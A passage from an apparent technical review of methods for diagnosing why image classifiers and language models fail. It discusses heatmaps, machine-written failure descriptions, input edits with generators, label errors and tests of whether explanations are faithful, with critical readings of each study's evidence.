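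Eighteen practitioners then had an hour to decide whether the network was ready for use. They could look at heatmaps, lists of named features that the network seemed to rely on, error statistics and notes on what an expert would look for. Crowd workers had named the features from heatmaps, as in *What do You Mean?*. Two-thirds of the participants found bugs. On average, participants found 3.5 bugs along with suitable repairs, and some found as many as seven. The charts of these results leave out three experienced practitioners who found fewer than two bugs, mainly because they did not want to look for bugs by examining features.

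Most participants used low-level and high-level explanations together. The lists let them quickly spot common problems, such as a reliance on cactuses or water, while photographs and heatmaps were more helpful for rare errors. For example, the lists showed that the network associated red with pine grosbeaks. Participants then looked at the only American goldfinch the network had mistaken for a pine grosbeak and saw that the brightness of the photograph made the bird look red. The lists could not have shown this because they had no entry for brightness. This is better evidence than the 2023 questionnaire that the two levels complement each other, because the participants used the explanations to diagnose a network with known flaws.

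The study had no comparison group without explanations, so it can't show how many bugs people would have found from the photographs and error rates alone. Participants also didn't retrain the network to test their repairs. Some of them formed a theory from a handful of images and did not check it against others, the kind of mistake that Johnson and colleagues later measured. One participant decided that the network relied on colour for most species, looked at more birds with this idea in mind, and stopped searching for other bugs. Participants rarely considered that the network might give right answers for bad reasons until the researchers prompted them.

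### Descriptions written by language models

Newer tools use language models and vision-language models to write the descriptions, so people only have to read and judge them. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) reverses the usual order by starting with the words. A GPT model proposes attributes of the object, the background and the whole image, such as "object pose" or "image sharpness", and then labels every image. A search program then looks for combinations of labels on which the tested model does at least 20 points worse than average.

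This avoids one of the problems with Domino and PlaneSpot, because a HiBug2 group contains every image with the given labels, including those the model got right, whose omission would inflate the error rate. But HiBug2 tries so many combinations of labels that some may do badly by chance. For a classifier of five kinds of bear, it reported 1,086 failing combinations of three labels, each of which needed only ten images to qualify. The classifier was right 71 per cent of the time, so a random group of ten images had about a 13 per cent chance of scoring at least 20 points below average. Some of the 1,086 groups are probably flukes, which testing on new images would reveal.

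In tests of this kind, Chen and colleagues used HiBug2 to predict further combinations of labels on which a model would do badly, either by replacing one label with a similar one or by asking GPT for likely problems. Performance on the predicted groups was 7.6 to 64.6 per cent lower than overall, depending on the task and the method. They also fine-tuned the bear classifier on 20 new images of white, sitting teddy bears, one of the failing groups. Accuracy on that group rose from 50 to 87.5 per cent, while accuracy on groups with neither label fell from 82.9 to 79.1 per cent. The description was good enough to guide a repair, but the result doesn't show whether the colour, the pose or something else had caused the errors.

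In a larger repair test, adding 500 images chosen with HiBug2 raised the bear classifier's accuracy from 78.0 to 83.9 per cent, compared with 81.7 per cent for 500 random images. Most of the gain therefore came from more data. The test set had only 250 images, so the classifier got five or six more images right with HiBug2's selection than with the random one.

There is much less evidence on whether people benefit from HiBug2. Four practitioners compared it with its predecessor, HiBug, and all preferred HiBug2 on each of four criteria, including how coherent the groups were and how useful they were for repair. The researchers did not test whether these practitioners understood the classifier's failures any better.

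*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the older order, in which a program groups the errors first. A vision-language model then answers questions about each error, such as whether something blocks the view of the car. A language model generates follow-up questions and a possible cause for each error, then summarises these causes for the whole group. Six experts in driver assistance used VISLIX for half an hour and were mostly positive, although two found the explanations superficial.

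Some of VISLIX's explanations were wrong. According to its summary of one group of errors by a dog detector, the detector had mistaken towels, pillows or furniture for parts of a dog. The researchers think it more likely that these objects hid part of the dog. The explanations of individual errors were often correct that the detector had found only part of the animal, and the language model apparently made the mistake when it combined them. VISLIX also attributed a group of errors by a chair detector to fabric, spheres and wigs, when the real problem seemed to be that the detections were very small.

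VISLIX lets users test their own ideas, but the tests aren't always fair. One expert suspected that snow made cars harder to detect and searched for "Car in the snow weather". The resulting group had five false detections and eight missed cars, with a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which implies only three correct detections. The search looks through explanations of errors and then adds correct detections that closely resemble them, so it can miss many snowy photographs in which the detector worked well. The expert concluded that snow could affect the detector, which may be true, but the test had the same bias as the example of giraffes next to trees.

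A better sign is that the descriptions helped improve a model that detects people. Yan and colleagues used them to find similar training images, then trained the model on those images for one more round. Its score on a standard measure of detection accuracy rose from 75.4 to 78.5, while another round on the original data lowered it to 72.7. However, choosing images by their resemblance to the failing ones, without using descriptions, worked about as well (78.8).

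*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a check of its descriptions against the model's errors. A language model proposes descriptions such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and a vision-language model scores how well each object fits. If a description captures a real weakness, errors should become more common as the fit improves. GH-ESD kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" and rejected "very distant cars" because the errors for the latter showed no consistent trend. Its standard rule looks for the steepest trend in any short stretch of the data, and such a trend can easily arise by chance. But a stricter test based on rank correlations, with a correction for testing many descriptions, performed about equally well.

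The researchers compared the output of GH-ESD and HiBug2 with failures that three computer vision experts had defined. Of GH-ESD's 102 descriptions, 74 per cent matched one of these failures, and the descriptions together covered 90 per cent of the experts' failures. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of labels, of which 36 per cent matched, and covered 71 per cent of the failures. The researchers used a language model to identify matches. The comparison also leaves out any failure the experts overlooked, because the researchers replaced the detectors' outputs with the correct answers for all objects outside the failures the experts had defined.

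One GH-ESD description did apply to other data. The researchers used the description of partly hidden bicycles to find similar cases in a separate training set, then gave those cases extra weight when fine-tuning a detector. The detector's bicycle score rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the bicycle images raised it to 28.6.

Checking a description is easier for models that generate images, because the description can serve as the input. Researchers don't have to search a fixed collection for matching images, the step at which Johnson and colleagues lost 44 of their 180 descriptions. *FailureAtlas* (2025) builds prompts from combinations of objects and attributes and tests whether the generator draws them correctly. It found failures in Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 247,430 of the 439,467 combinations it explored.

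Recent studies have therefore begun to check descriptions against data, but those descriptions come from language models or search programs, not people. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2023 experiment by asking people to write down where a model fails after using one of these tools, and then measuring the model on images that match what they wrote. It is unknown whether someone who reads descriptions from HiBug2 or VISLIX would be right more often than someone who looks through a folder of Domino's images.

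## Testing a proposed cause by changing the input

The expert who used VISLIX to search for cars in snow could not have shown that snow caused the errors, even with a complete search, because snowy photographs may also be darker or show emptier roads. A stronger test, called an intervention, is to add snow to a photograph, change nothing else and run the network again. Heatmaps and traits shared by all the failing images don't show what would happen after such a change.

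In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) edited images to test a cause that heatmaps had suggested. They studied an older type of image classifier, not a neural network, that was good at recognising horses. Its heatmaps concentrated on a corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a small text tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag significantly lowered the score for "horse", and pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the output from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained for the same task hardly reacted to the missing tag.

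Detect, the tool from *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, uses an image generator to change features that can't be cut and pasted the way a tag can, such as the slant of a digit or the lighting on a face.

### Changing one feature of a generated face

The generator is StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic images from settings called channels. The version for faces has 9,088 channels, each of which ideally controls a single visible trait, such as eyebrow height. Chen and colleagues used it to study classifiers that detect whether a person is wearing eyeglasses.

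Detect starts with a random face and estimates which channels matter to the classifier by calculating the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to every channel, much as a gradient heatmap does for pixels. In a trial with 50 faces, the best version used SmoothGrad with ten noisy copies. It took 5.8 seconds, and changing the channels it picked lowered the score by 0.58 on average. A version that nudges each channel in turn instead of using gradients took 140 seconds and lowered the score by an average of only 0.06.

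Detect keeps up to 15 channels per layer of the generator. It moves one of them by a fixed amount, in the direction that should lower the classifier's score, and generates the face again. If the score falls by more than 40 per cent, the channel counts as influential.

A VLM then receives the original face, the altered face and a mask that marks the differences. It judges only whether eyeglasses have appeared or disappeared. If its answers for a channel differ between faces, the majority answer is used.

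For features that do matter to the task, Detect also searches for the smallest change that flips the classifier's output. The VLM relabels these borderline images, since the correct label may have changed.

### When a feature counts as spurious

Chen and colleagues define three kinds of feature by comparing pairs of images, x and x′, that differ only in the feature φ:

- φ is *task-relevant* if the right answer differs for at least one such pair.
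- φ is *task-irrelevant* if the right answer is the same for every such pair.
- φ is *spurious* if it is task-irrelevant and, for at least one such pair,

$$|F_t(x') - F_t(x)| > \tau$$

Here F_t is the classifier's score for class t, and τ is the threshold, which is 40 per cent of the original score in the eyeglasses experiment.

For a classifier that detects glasses, the presence of glasses is relevant because removing them changes the right answer, while the shape of the eyebrows is irrelevant. In the paper's examples, altering irrelevant features such as the eyebrows made the classifier less confident about one face and led it to output "no glasses" for another face that still had them. These features are therefore spurious, even though the classifier correctly classified 99.7 per cent of ordinary test photographs.

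Because the VLM's question is narrow, a reasonable response can look like a shortcut. For example, Detect reported frame style as a spurious feature. Thinner frames do not change the right answer, but they can make glasses harder to see, so a lower score may be justified.

Chen and colleagues had 69 crowd workers answer 1,069 questions to find out whether VLMs judge such changes as people do. Some questions were about whether the relevant feature had changed, and others were about the right label for a borderline image. They show the agreement rates only in a chart, but report that the first kind of question was harder for VLMs and that all but one VLM came close to the level of human agreement on the second. They chose a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, because it combined high agreement with low cost.

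### What Detect and SpRAy found

Chen and colleagues ran Detect on two eyeglasses classifiers, using 88 random faces for each. They had trained every layer of the first, ResNet50, on photographs of faces. The second, SWAG, is a larger pretrained network, and they had trained only its final layers.

| | ResNet50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Influential channels | 236 | 450 |
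| Influential in more than one image | 94 | 60 |
| Relevant channels | 68 | 39 |
| Spurious channels | 36 | 56 |
| Relevant share | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The classifiers are almost equally accurate, but SWAG seems to depend more on features that should not matter. Its main spurious features were broad ones such as lighting and face width, while ResNet50's included eyebrow height and clothing.

The last three rows cover only channels that were influential in more than one image. There are 94 of these for ResNet50 and 60 for SWAG, yet the relevant and spurious channels add up to 104 and 95. Presumably some channels count as both, because they changed the glasses in some faces but not in others. If so, at least 10 of ResNet50's channels and 35 of SWAG's were counted twice, and the division into relevant and spurious is much less clear than the ratios suggest.

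The comparison method was SpRAy, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019. Like HUDD, it clusters heatmaps made with LRP, but it looks for different ways a classifier reaches the same output, right or wrong. For the horse photographs, it found four: a horse with a rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. It also showed that a neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the image. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

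SpRAy was less informative about eyeglasses. Its calculation suggested nine clusters, but a plot of the heatmaps showed a mostly continuous cloud. Many heatmaps highlighted the area around the glasses, which could mean that the classifier used the glasses, the style of the frames or the eyebrows just above them. Changing the input can distinguish between these possibilities.

This comparison of the two methods is incomplete. Chen and colleagues do not specify which classifier the heatmaps came from or count the spurious features that SpRAy found. They also had no list of the shortcuts the classifiers actually used, so they could not check how many of Detect's findings were correct.

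Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on known shortcuts, using nine sets of images in which an irrelevant feature, such as a watermark, usually went with one answer. In eight of the sets, the rarest combinations of feature and answer made up only 1 per cent of the images. SpRAy separated the images almost perfectly when the shortcut was a bright or dark background, but for four sets the researchers could not obtain all the usable groups they needed. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they had to draw the boundaries between groups by hand.

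SpRAy sometimes grouped images by another feature. It grouped one set of tissue images by a black bar that appeared only in healthy samples, and photographs of blond and dark-haired people by background colour. Both could be real shortcuts, but Delzer and Bender did not test them by changing the images.

### Edits that change more than one thing

Changing an input is a weaker test of a proposed cause when the change also alters other features. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that StyleGAN's channels are not fully separable and cite a disentanglement score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect. The score comes from *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020), which measured how far each channel captured at most one of 31 facial attributes. It does not mean that 75 per cent of channels control a single trait, and it can't detect side effects on traits outside the list. The same channels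 scored 0.63 on a second set of images and attributes.

Traits can become linked because they occur together in the training photographs. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) found that making a face older in StyleGAN could also add eyeglasses. This happened with an earlier set of settings, which scores only 0.54 for disentanglement, but it shows how such a test can mislead. If someone changed a face's age this way and an eyeglasses classifier responded, they would wrongly attribute the response to age instead of the change in the glasses.

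If an edit clearly alters the relevant feature and slightly alters something else, Detect counts the feature as relevant. This rule sometimes avoids wrongly faulting the classifier, but it hides cases in which the classifier responded to the slight change.

The new image may also look unnatural, and the classifier may respond to that instead of the intended change. Chen and colleagues chose the size of the change to avoid visible artefacts and measured how much of each image's structure remained. Neither precaution shows that people would find the altered faces realistic.

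A generator can also leave out details that a classifier uses. *Explaining in Style* (2021) presents StylEx, a forerunner of Detect that trains the generator together with the classifier. For a classifier of eye disease, changing up to ten features with StylEx flipped the output for every retinal image. Changing features with an ordinary generator flipped none, because that generator had learned to produce only healthy retinas. Detect uses generators trained without the classifier, so Detect's failure to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists.

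Some causes also work only in combination. In one StylEx example, three changes to a picture of a leaf each had a small effect, but together they flipped the output from "sick" to "healthy". A method that changes one feature at a time could miss all three.

### A feature that matters in one image

Chen and colleagues define spurious features so that a single pair of images is enough to identify one. But only 40 per cent of ResNet50's influential channels, and 13 per cent of SWAG's, were influential in more than one image. The ratios in the table exclude the other channels, which may reflect quirks of particular faces.

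Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, measured such quirks with pictures of two imaginary animals that are built from blocks and differ in leg position. When the legs were ambiguous in the training images, colour gave some information about which animal was shown, but the background and the bend of the body gave none. Because a program drew the pictures, the researchers could change one attribute and keep the rest the same.

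| Attribute changed | Outputs that flipped | Variation in the score that the change explains |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 41.7% | 93% |
| Colour | 7.1% | 75% |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 31% |
| Bend of the body | 3.6% | 0% |
| Background | 2.6% | 1% |

Bending the body flipped the output almost as often as changing the shape of the blocks, but the same bend could raise the score for one picture and lower it for another. The network had not learned a rule such as "bent animals are Stretchies", so bending would not explain a group of failures.

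Detect could easily flag this kind of noise as a shortcut, because it chooses a separate direction for each face, whichever one lowers the score. A stricter test would move the feature in the same direction in many new images and check whether the score usually changes the same way. For the misread 5s, opening the upper part should correct most of the failures in the group.

### Retraining on altered images

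Chen and colleagues also retrained the last layer of ResNet50 on a mixture of 80 per cent original photographs and 20 per cent altered faces. Accuracy on held-out altered faces rose from 93.5 to 100 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at 99.7 per cent. But the held-out faces came from the same generator as the altered training faces, and the researchers did not run Detect again to see whether eyebrows or clothing had less influence. The network may have become better at classifying this generator's borderline images while still relying on the same shortcuts.

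Delzer and Bender's experiments are more informative because they tested retrained networks on images where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. One of their methods, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), changes an image slightly so that the classifier's output flips. A teacher then decides whether the correct label has changed too. Suppose the output flips from "not smiling" to "smiling" because a watermark became bolder, while the mouth stayed the same. CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with the label "not smiling".

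In one of the two smile experiments, the average accuracy across four equally weighted groups rose from 51.3 to 79.6 per cent. The watermark pointed to the wrong answer in two of these groups, so the network must have relied on it less after the repair. Compared with four other repair methods, CFKD had the best average in six of the nine sets, but it brought no improvement in one set of tissue images. A network trained on balanced data acted as the teacher in place of a human expert. Real experts might make more mistakes, and they would have to judge several altered versions of every image.

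### Injecting failures into reasoning problems

Researchers can also change text inputs. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) presents a method for explaining, at three levels, how language models succeed or fail at reasoning problems.

For a single problem, the model writes out its steps without intermediate results or the answer. A second language model, with tools such as a calculator, tries to reach the right answer from these steps alone. When GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the steps, the second model succeeded on about 95 per cent of the competition mathematics problems GPT-4o-mini had solved, but on only 39 per cent of the solved questions that required facts from several documents. The test is poorly suited to failures, because an accurate record of a mistaken calculation leads to the wrong answer and so would fail.

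At the second level, TRUE changes a problem's numbers, names or conditions without changing how it is solved, then combines the model's steps across these versions into a graph. A step that is correct and works in four out of five versions gets a weight of 0.8. Another language model used these graphs to predict success on similar problems. In eight of ten groups, its predictions were better than those based on repeated attempts at the original problem. They were slightly worse in the other two.

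At the third level, TRUE looks for failure modes in a whole class of problems. A language model compares wrong solutions with correct ones and proposes conditions that make errors more likely. TRUE then adds these conditions to problems the model had solved and removes them from problems it had not. If an edit changes the right answer, TRUE works out the new one.

To divide responsibility among several failure modes, TRUE uses Shapley values. The value of mode i is its average effect over all the orders in which someone could add the modes:

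$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{K!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(B_\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(B_\pi)\bigr]$$

K is the number of modes, so there are K! possible orders. For each order π, B_π is the set of modes added before mode i, and v is the result for a set of modes. Yang defines v as correctness, which would give harmful modes negative values, but reports positive ones. The following invented example therefore uses the error rate. Suppose a model struggles with problems that include an irrelevant number or require a change of units:

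| Failure modes in the problem | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Irrelevant number | 30% |
| Change of units | 20% |
| Both | 70% |

Adding the irrelevant number first raises the error rate by 20 points, and adding it second raises it by 50, so its Shapley value is 35 points. Changing the units adds 10 points if done first and 40 if done second, so its value is 25. The two values add up to the full increase of 60 points. Testing each alone would have accounted for only 30 points, because the other 30 occur only when both are present.

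Yang applied this to six classes of problems with five failure modes each. The highest value was 0.37, for calculating areas in basic mathematics. The modes with the highest values in other classes included overlooking constraints in logic puzzles (0.25) and updating a variable unconditionally in programs with loops (0.27).

These rankings are not very stable. Yang repeated the analysis on samples of different sizes and found mostly the same modes each time, but in a different order. With 40 problems per class, the rank correlations were between 0.33 and 0.44. For five modes, a correlation of 0.4 means two rankings order three of the ten pairs differently. An engineer could use the list to decide what to investigate, but should not put much weight on which mode comes first.

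The choice of problems could also exaggerate the effects. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem in a class. After a meaningless edit, it would fail about half of the problems it had solved and solve about half of those it had failed. Adding failure modes only to solved problems and removing them only from failed ones would make this random variation look like a strong effect. Rewriting the same problems without adding or removing a failure mode would show how much of the change is due to chance, but Yang reports no such control.

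### Whether the explanations helped people

The Detect study did not ask its 69 participants whether its explanations helped them understand a classifier, and Yang did not test TRUE on people. The StylEx study showed that people can recognise the changes its generator makes, but it did not ask them to predict or diagnose anything. Participants correctly matched animations of the same feature 92 to 98 per cent of the time, and everyone who described the main feature of an age classifier used the word "glasses".

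Sixt and colleagues came closer to measuring usefulness by asking 240 people which attributes of the block animals mattered to the network. One group saw a series of images in which a generator gradually changed an animal to shift the network's output, while another saw a grid of 50 images sorted by the network's score. The altered images helped people identify some attributes more accurately, but overall the two groups did about equally well. A third group saw concepts that a program had extracted from the network, and did worse than the grid group.

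## Why an explanation can fail to name a cause people accept

For the ninth digit in the 2023 questionnaire, 17 of the 29 experts rejected every explanation. Their rejections don't show what went wrong. The explanations may have been false, or true but hard to interpret, or the digit may not have been a clear 5. There are at least eight possible reasons, and several can apply to the same digit. Different reasons need different remedies. For example, a longer list of properties won't help if the label is wrong.

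### A place without a property or a contrast

A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a network's output, but not which feature of that part mattered. Attaoui and colleagues give the example of a network that judges which way a head is turned. The heatmap for one face highlights the mouth and part of the nose, which could mean that the network responded to an open mouth, visible teeth or the mouth's position. An engineer has to compare several faces to find out.

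Most heatmaps also lack a contrast. To explain why the network output 9 instead of 5, a heatmap has to show what favoured 9 over 5. IG can do this because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(F_9 - F_5) = \mathrm{IG}_i(F_9) - \mathrm{IG}_i(F_5)$$

Suppose the lower curve of a misread 5 adds 0.3 to the scores for both 9 and 5. The stroke that nearly closes the upper part adds 0.4 to the score for 9 and subtracts 0.2 from the score for 5. An ordinary heatmap for 9 gives the two regions similar values, 0.3 and 0.4. A contrastive heatmap gives them 0 and 0.6, which singles out the closing stroke. The experts in the 2023 questionnaire could not make this comparison because they didn't know which digit the network had output.

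The lack of contrast would also fit Shen and Huang's finding that heatmaps made people worse at guessing errors between look-alike categories. But a location is sometimes enough, since 23 of the 29 experts accepted IG's heatmap for digit 2. Researchers could test whether the lack of contrast matters by giving some people the heatmap alone and others the same heatmap with a caption such as "read as a 9 because the upper part is nearly closed". A third group would need a false caption, because any fluent sentence might make a heatmap more convincing.

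### A property nobody listed

High-level explanations can only include properties that someone has listed and found a way to measure, so the questionnaire's feature map could not include the nearly closed upper part of a 5.

Experiments with SEDE, which describes groups of failures by simulator settings, give weak evidence that a richer vocabulary helps. Fahmy and colleagues found that SEDE generated matching images for all 11 groups of failures with a more detailed simulator, but for only 16 of 20 with a simpler one. They attribute the misses to their limited control over the simpler simulator. However, if the choice of simulator made no difference, all four misses among the 31 groups would still fall on the simpler one about 15 per cent of the time.

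If researchers add enough properties, some combination will fit almost any group of failures by accident, as probably happened with some of HiBug2's 1,086 failing combinations of labels. It might be better to ask people to describe in their own words what could mislead a reader of the digit. If many of them name the same missing property, researchers can add it, then check whether people accept the new explanation and whether changing the property corrects the output.

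### An input that is ambiguous, invalid or mislabelled

People may reject every explanation of a network's error because the network didn't really make an error. This is a particular risk with generated inputs. Riccio and Tonella had each of five generators produce 100 images that started as a 5 but that a classifier no longer read as a 5. Two people labeled each image with a digit or "Not a handwritten digit". An image counted as valid if both chose a digit, even one other than 5. The percentages leave out images on which the two people disagreed.

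| Generator | What it changes | Valid | Valid images that were still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Lighting and patches of pixels | 81% | 92% |
| DLFuzz | Adds slight noise to the pixels | 100% | 99% |
| Sinvad | The numbers from which an autoencoder draws the digit | 100% | 58% |
| Feature Perturbations | The early layers of an image generator | 99% | 54% |
| DeepJanus | The control points of the digit's curves | 100% | 93% |

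Sinvad and Feature Perturbations can gradually turn a 5 into a valid 6, because both use networks trained to generate digits. In tests on photographs of house numbers, people considered 90 per cent of Sinvad's images valid, but only 9 per cent of those still showed the original digit.

Automatic checks don't solve this problem. Riccio and Tonella tried two programs that test whether an image resembles the training data, and the programs accepted 97 and 100 per cent of Sinvad's digits. A 5 that has become a 6 passes because it looks like other digits in the training data.

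Zohdinasab and colleagues cite this study as evidence that DeepJanus and Sinvad produce the highest share of valid images that keep their label. For handwritten digits, its figures support this only for DeepJanus, and DLFuzz did better still. If the same rates applied to the 250 digits in the grouping comparison, about 86 of Sinvad's 204 and two of DeepJanus's 35 would no longer be 5s, roughly a third of the total. The rates may differ, though, because the two studies tested different classifiers.

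Newer generators can produce worse images. Maryam and colleagues used a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to produce 87 handwritten digits that a classifier got wrong. Their two judges agreed that 35 of these showed a digit, and only 12 still showed the original one. The same type of model did much better on photographs of pizza, where all 73 images were valid and 86 per cent still showed a pizza. The researchers suggest that the model struggled to adapt to greyscale digits because it was originally trained on colour images.

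Real data contains errors too. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten popular test sets, including the sources of the digits and film reviews in the 2023 study. An algorithm flagged examples where a trained model strongly favoured a different label. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged example, and the original label counted as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it.

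For the digits, the algorithm flagged 100 of the 10,000 test images, and the workers rejected the labels of 15, or 0.15 per cent of the test set. For the film reviews, they rejected 725 of 25,000 labels, or 2.9 per cent. These are minimum figures, since nobody checked the examples that the algorithm didn't flag.

Even when only 0.15 per cent of labels are wrong, they can make up a large share of an accurate network's apparent failures. The digit classifier in the 2023 study was 99.8 per cent accurate, so it made about 20 errors on the test set. For 10 of the 15 rejected labels, most workers agreed on a different digit. If the classifier also output that digit each time, about half of its apparent errors were errors in the labels. The review classifier made about 3,000 errors, and the 725 doubtful reviews could account for up to 24 per cent of them. Most of those reviews were ambiguous rather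 than clearly mislabelled, because no answer won a majority for 552 of them.

People make mistakes too, so a corrected label isn't always right. The algorithm also flagged an image that is probably a badly drawn 5, and the workers kept its original label. A simple check is to show the image to people who know neither its label nor the network's output. If most of them don't read it as a 5, there is little point in looking for a fault in the network.

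### Patterns that people don't perceive

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that a network may rely on patterns that predict the right answer but that people can't see. The paper calls a pattern non-robust if it is useful on ordinary images but its effect can be reversed by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. Networks may depend on these patterns because training only rewards right answers.

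To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered ordinary photographs very slightly so that a network put each one in a randomly chosen wrong category. They then trained a new network on the altered photographs, labelled with these wrong categories. To a person, this training set is nonsense, with dogs labelled as ships and trucks as cats. Yet the new network correctly classified 63 per cent of ordinary test photographs, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of ships and cats.

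Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran made tiny changes that fooled a network but contained no pattern another network could learn from. Li and colleagues found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that non-robust patterns lost most of their usefulness when networks were trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images. These patterns may therefore be shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

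In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) examined how changes to a photograph that are too small to see affect concepts that people can name. They used CLIP to estimate which of two concepts was closer to a network's internal representation of a photograph. For a truck, "wheels" should be closer than "tail". After the changes, the network misclassified every photograph, and most of the comparisons relevant to trucks had shifted. A faithful explanation might then be that the network no longer detected wheels, but someone who can plainly see the wheels would probably reject it.

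All these experiments used deliberately altered images, so they don't show how often invisible patterns cause ordinary failures. A network can also misread an unaltered 5 because it is badly drawn. One could test for an invisible cause by redrawing the 5 from its control points, as DeepJanus does, so that the strokes look the same but the pixel values differ. If people can't tell the two versions apart and the network reads only the new one correctly, the network must have responded to something people don't see.

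### An unfaithful heatmap

People may also reject a heatmap because it misrepresents what the network used. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output downwards, and making new heatmaps after each step. A heatmap that depends on what the network learned should change substantially. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed when the upper layers became random. Those heatmaps may look convincing because they resemble a drawing of the object's edges.

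The result for IG is more complicated. When the baseline is black, IG gives black pixels no score, so even a network with random weights produces a heatmap in the shape of the digit. An expert therefore cannot tell from a recognisable 5 whether the heatmap is faithful.

Binder and colleagues (2023) reassessed the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They point out that when only the upper layers are random, the lower layers still respond strongly to the same parts of the image. These parts are likely to keep influencing the output, so even a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same. The usual measures of change also favour noisy heatmaps, since two noisy heatmaps rarely look alike. A heatmap that ignores the weights entirely is still useless, but the test is not a good way to rank methods that respond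 to them.

Making explanations more faithful wouldn't necessarily make people accept more of them. In the study by Colin and colleagues, faithfulness did not explain why heatmaps failed to help people with the foxes. To test a heatmap for a single digit, an engineer can compare how the output changes when the marked pixels are erased and when the same number of unmarked pixels in the stroke are erased instead. If the effects are equal, the heatmap has probably not identified what mattered.

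### A cause in the training data or one part of the network

Sometimes the cause is in the training data rather than the input. *Confident Learning* (2019) describes the algorithm that Northcutt and colleagues later used, and reports "blatant label errors" in the digit training set too. If some of the round-topped 5s in that set had the label 9, the network could have learned its mistake from them. No heatmap or feature map of the misread 5 would show this. But a few wrong labels among thousands of digits may have little effect, so to confirm the cause, an engineer would have to correct them, retrain the network several times and see whether it still misread the same 5s.

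Hu and colleagues tried to find which part of a network caused its errors. They divided an image classifier into an encoder, which turns a photograph into 512 numbers, and a head, which uses those numbers to choose one of ten categories. They then learned a formula that translates the encoder's numbers into the numbers CLIP uses. For each error, CLIP classified the photograph twice, once directly and once from the translated numbers.

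If CLIP classified the photograph correctly but not the encoder's translated numbers, the encoder had probably lost the necessary information. In one case, CLIP recognised a ship in the photograph but chose "frog" from the translated numbers, so Hu and colleagues blamed the encoder. In another, CLIP chose "ship" both times, but the classifier output "dog". The encoder had apparently kept enough information to identify the ship, so Hu and colleagues blamed the head.

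The classifier made 163 errors on 5,000 test photographs. CLIP correctly classified 145 of the photographs the classifier got wrong, and the method attributed 61 of those 145 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. The distinction matters for repair because retraining the head is much easier than retraining the whole network.

To check the method, Hu and colleagues damaged parts of the network on purpose by randomising some of its weights:

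| Part they damaged | Errors attributed to the encoder | Errors attributed to the head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 84 |
| All the encoder's convolutional layers | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| One block of layers in the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The method identified the right component when the damage was to the head or was spread widely through the encoder. But when only one block of the encoder was damaged, it wrongly attributed 72 per cent of the errors to the head. A real fault may well be this localized, so some of the 84 errors attributed to the head may have come from the encoder.

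Correctly locating a fault only shows where to start a repair. To find a cause they could put into words, Hu and colleagues compared the concepts for correctly and incorrectly classified trucks. When the encoder was at fault, the biggest differences mostly involved wheels and text. But this group had only eight photographs, so one photograph could change a result by 12.5 percentage points.

### Several conditions at once

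A network may fail only when several conditions occur together. Fahmy and colleagues give the example of a driver whose head is turned more than 60 degrees while the light comes from an angle above 45 degrees, which leaves both eyes barely visible and in shadow. An explanation that mentions only the turned head seems wrong to anyone who has seen the network cope with turned heads in good light, and one that mentions only the side lighting seems wrong for a similar reason.

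This example is only an illustration, but Fahmy and colleagues also looked for combinations of settings in their data. In 20 of SEDE's 26 groups of failures, at least a quarter of the simulator settings varied less than half as much as in random images. The researchers conclude that these failures require a specific combination of settings. They may be right, but the measurement only shows that the images in a group are alike in several ways, and some of the shared settings could be irrelevant to the failures.

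An engineer can test whether two conditions together cause a failure by removing each in turn. If the network fails with both conditions but succeeds when either is missing, the combination is the cause. The number of tests grows quickly with the number of conditions, since ten conditions that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations.

### Readers who misjudge an explanation

A reader may also misunderstand a sound explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people explanations of models that predict health risks. Because the models were simple, the researchers knew the explanations were faithful and could attribute wrong answers to the readers.

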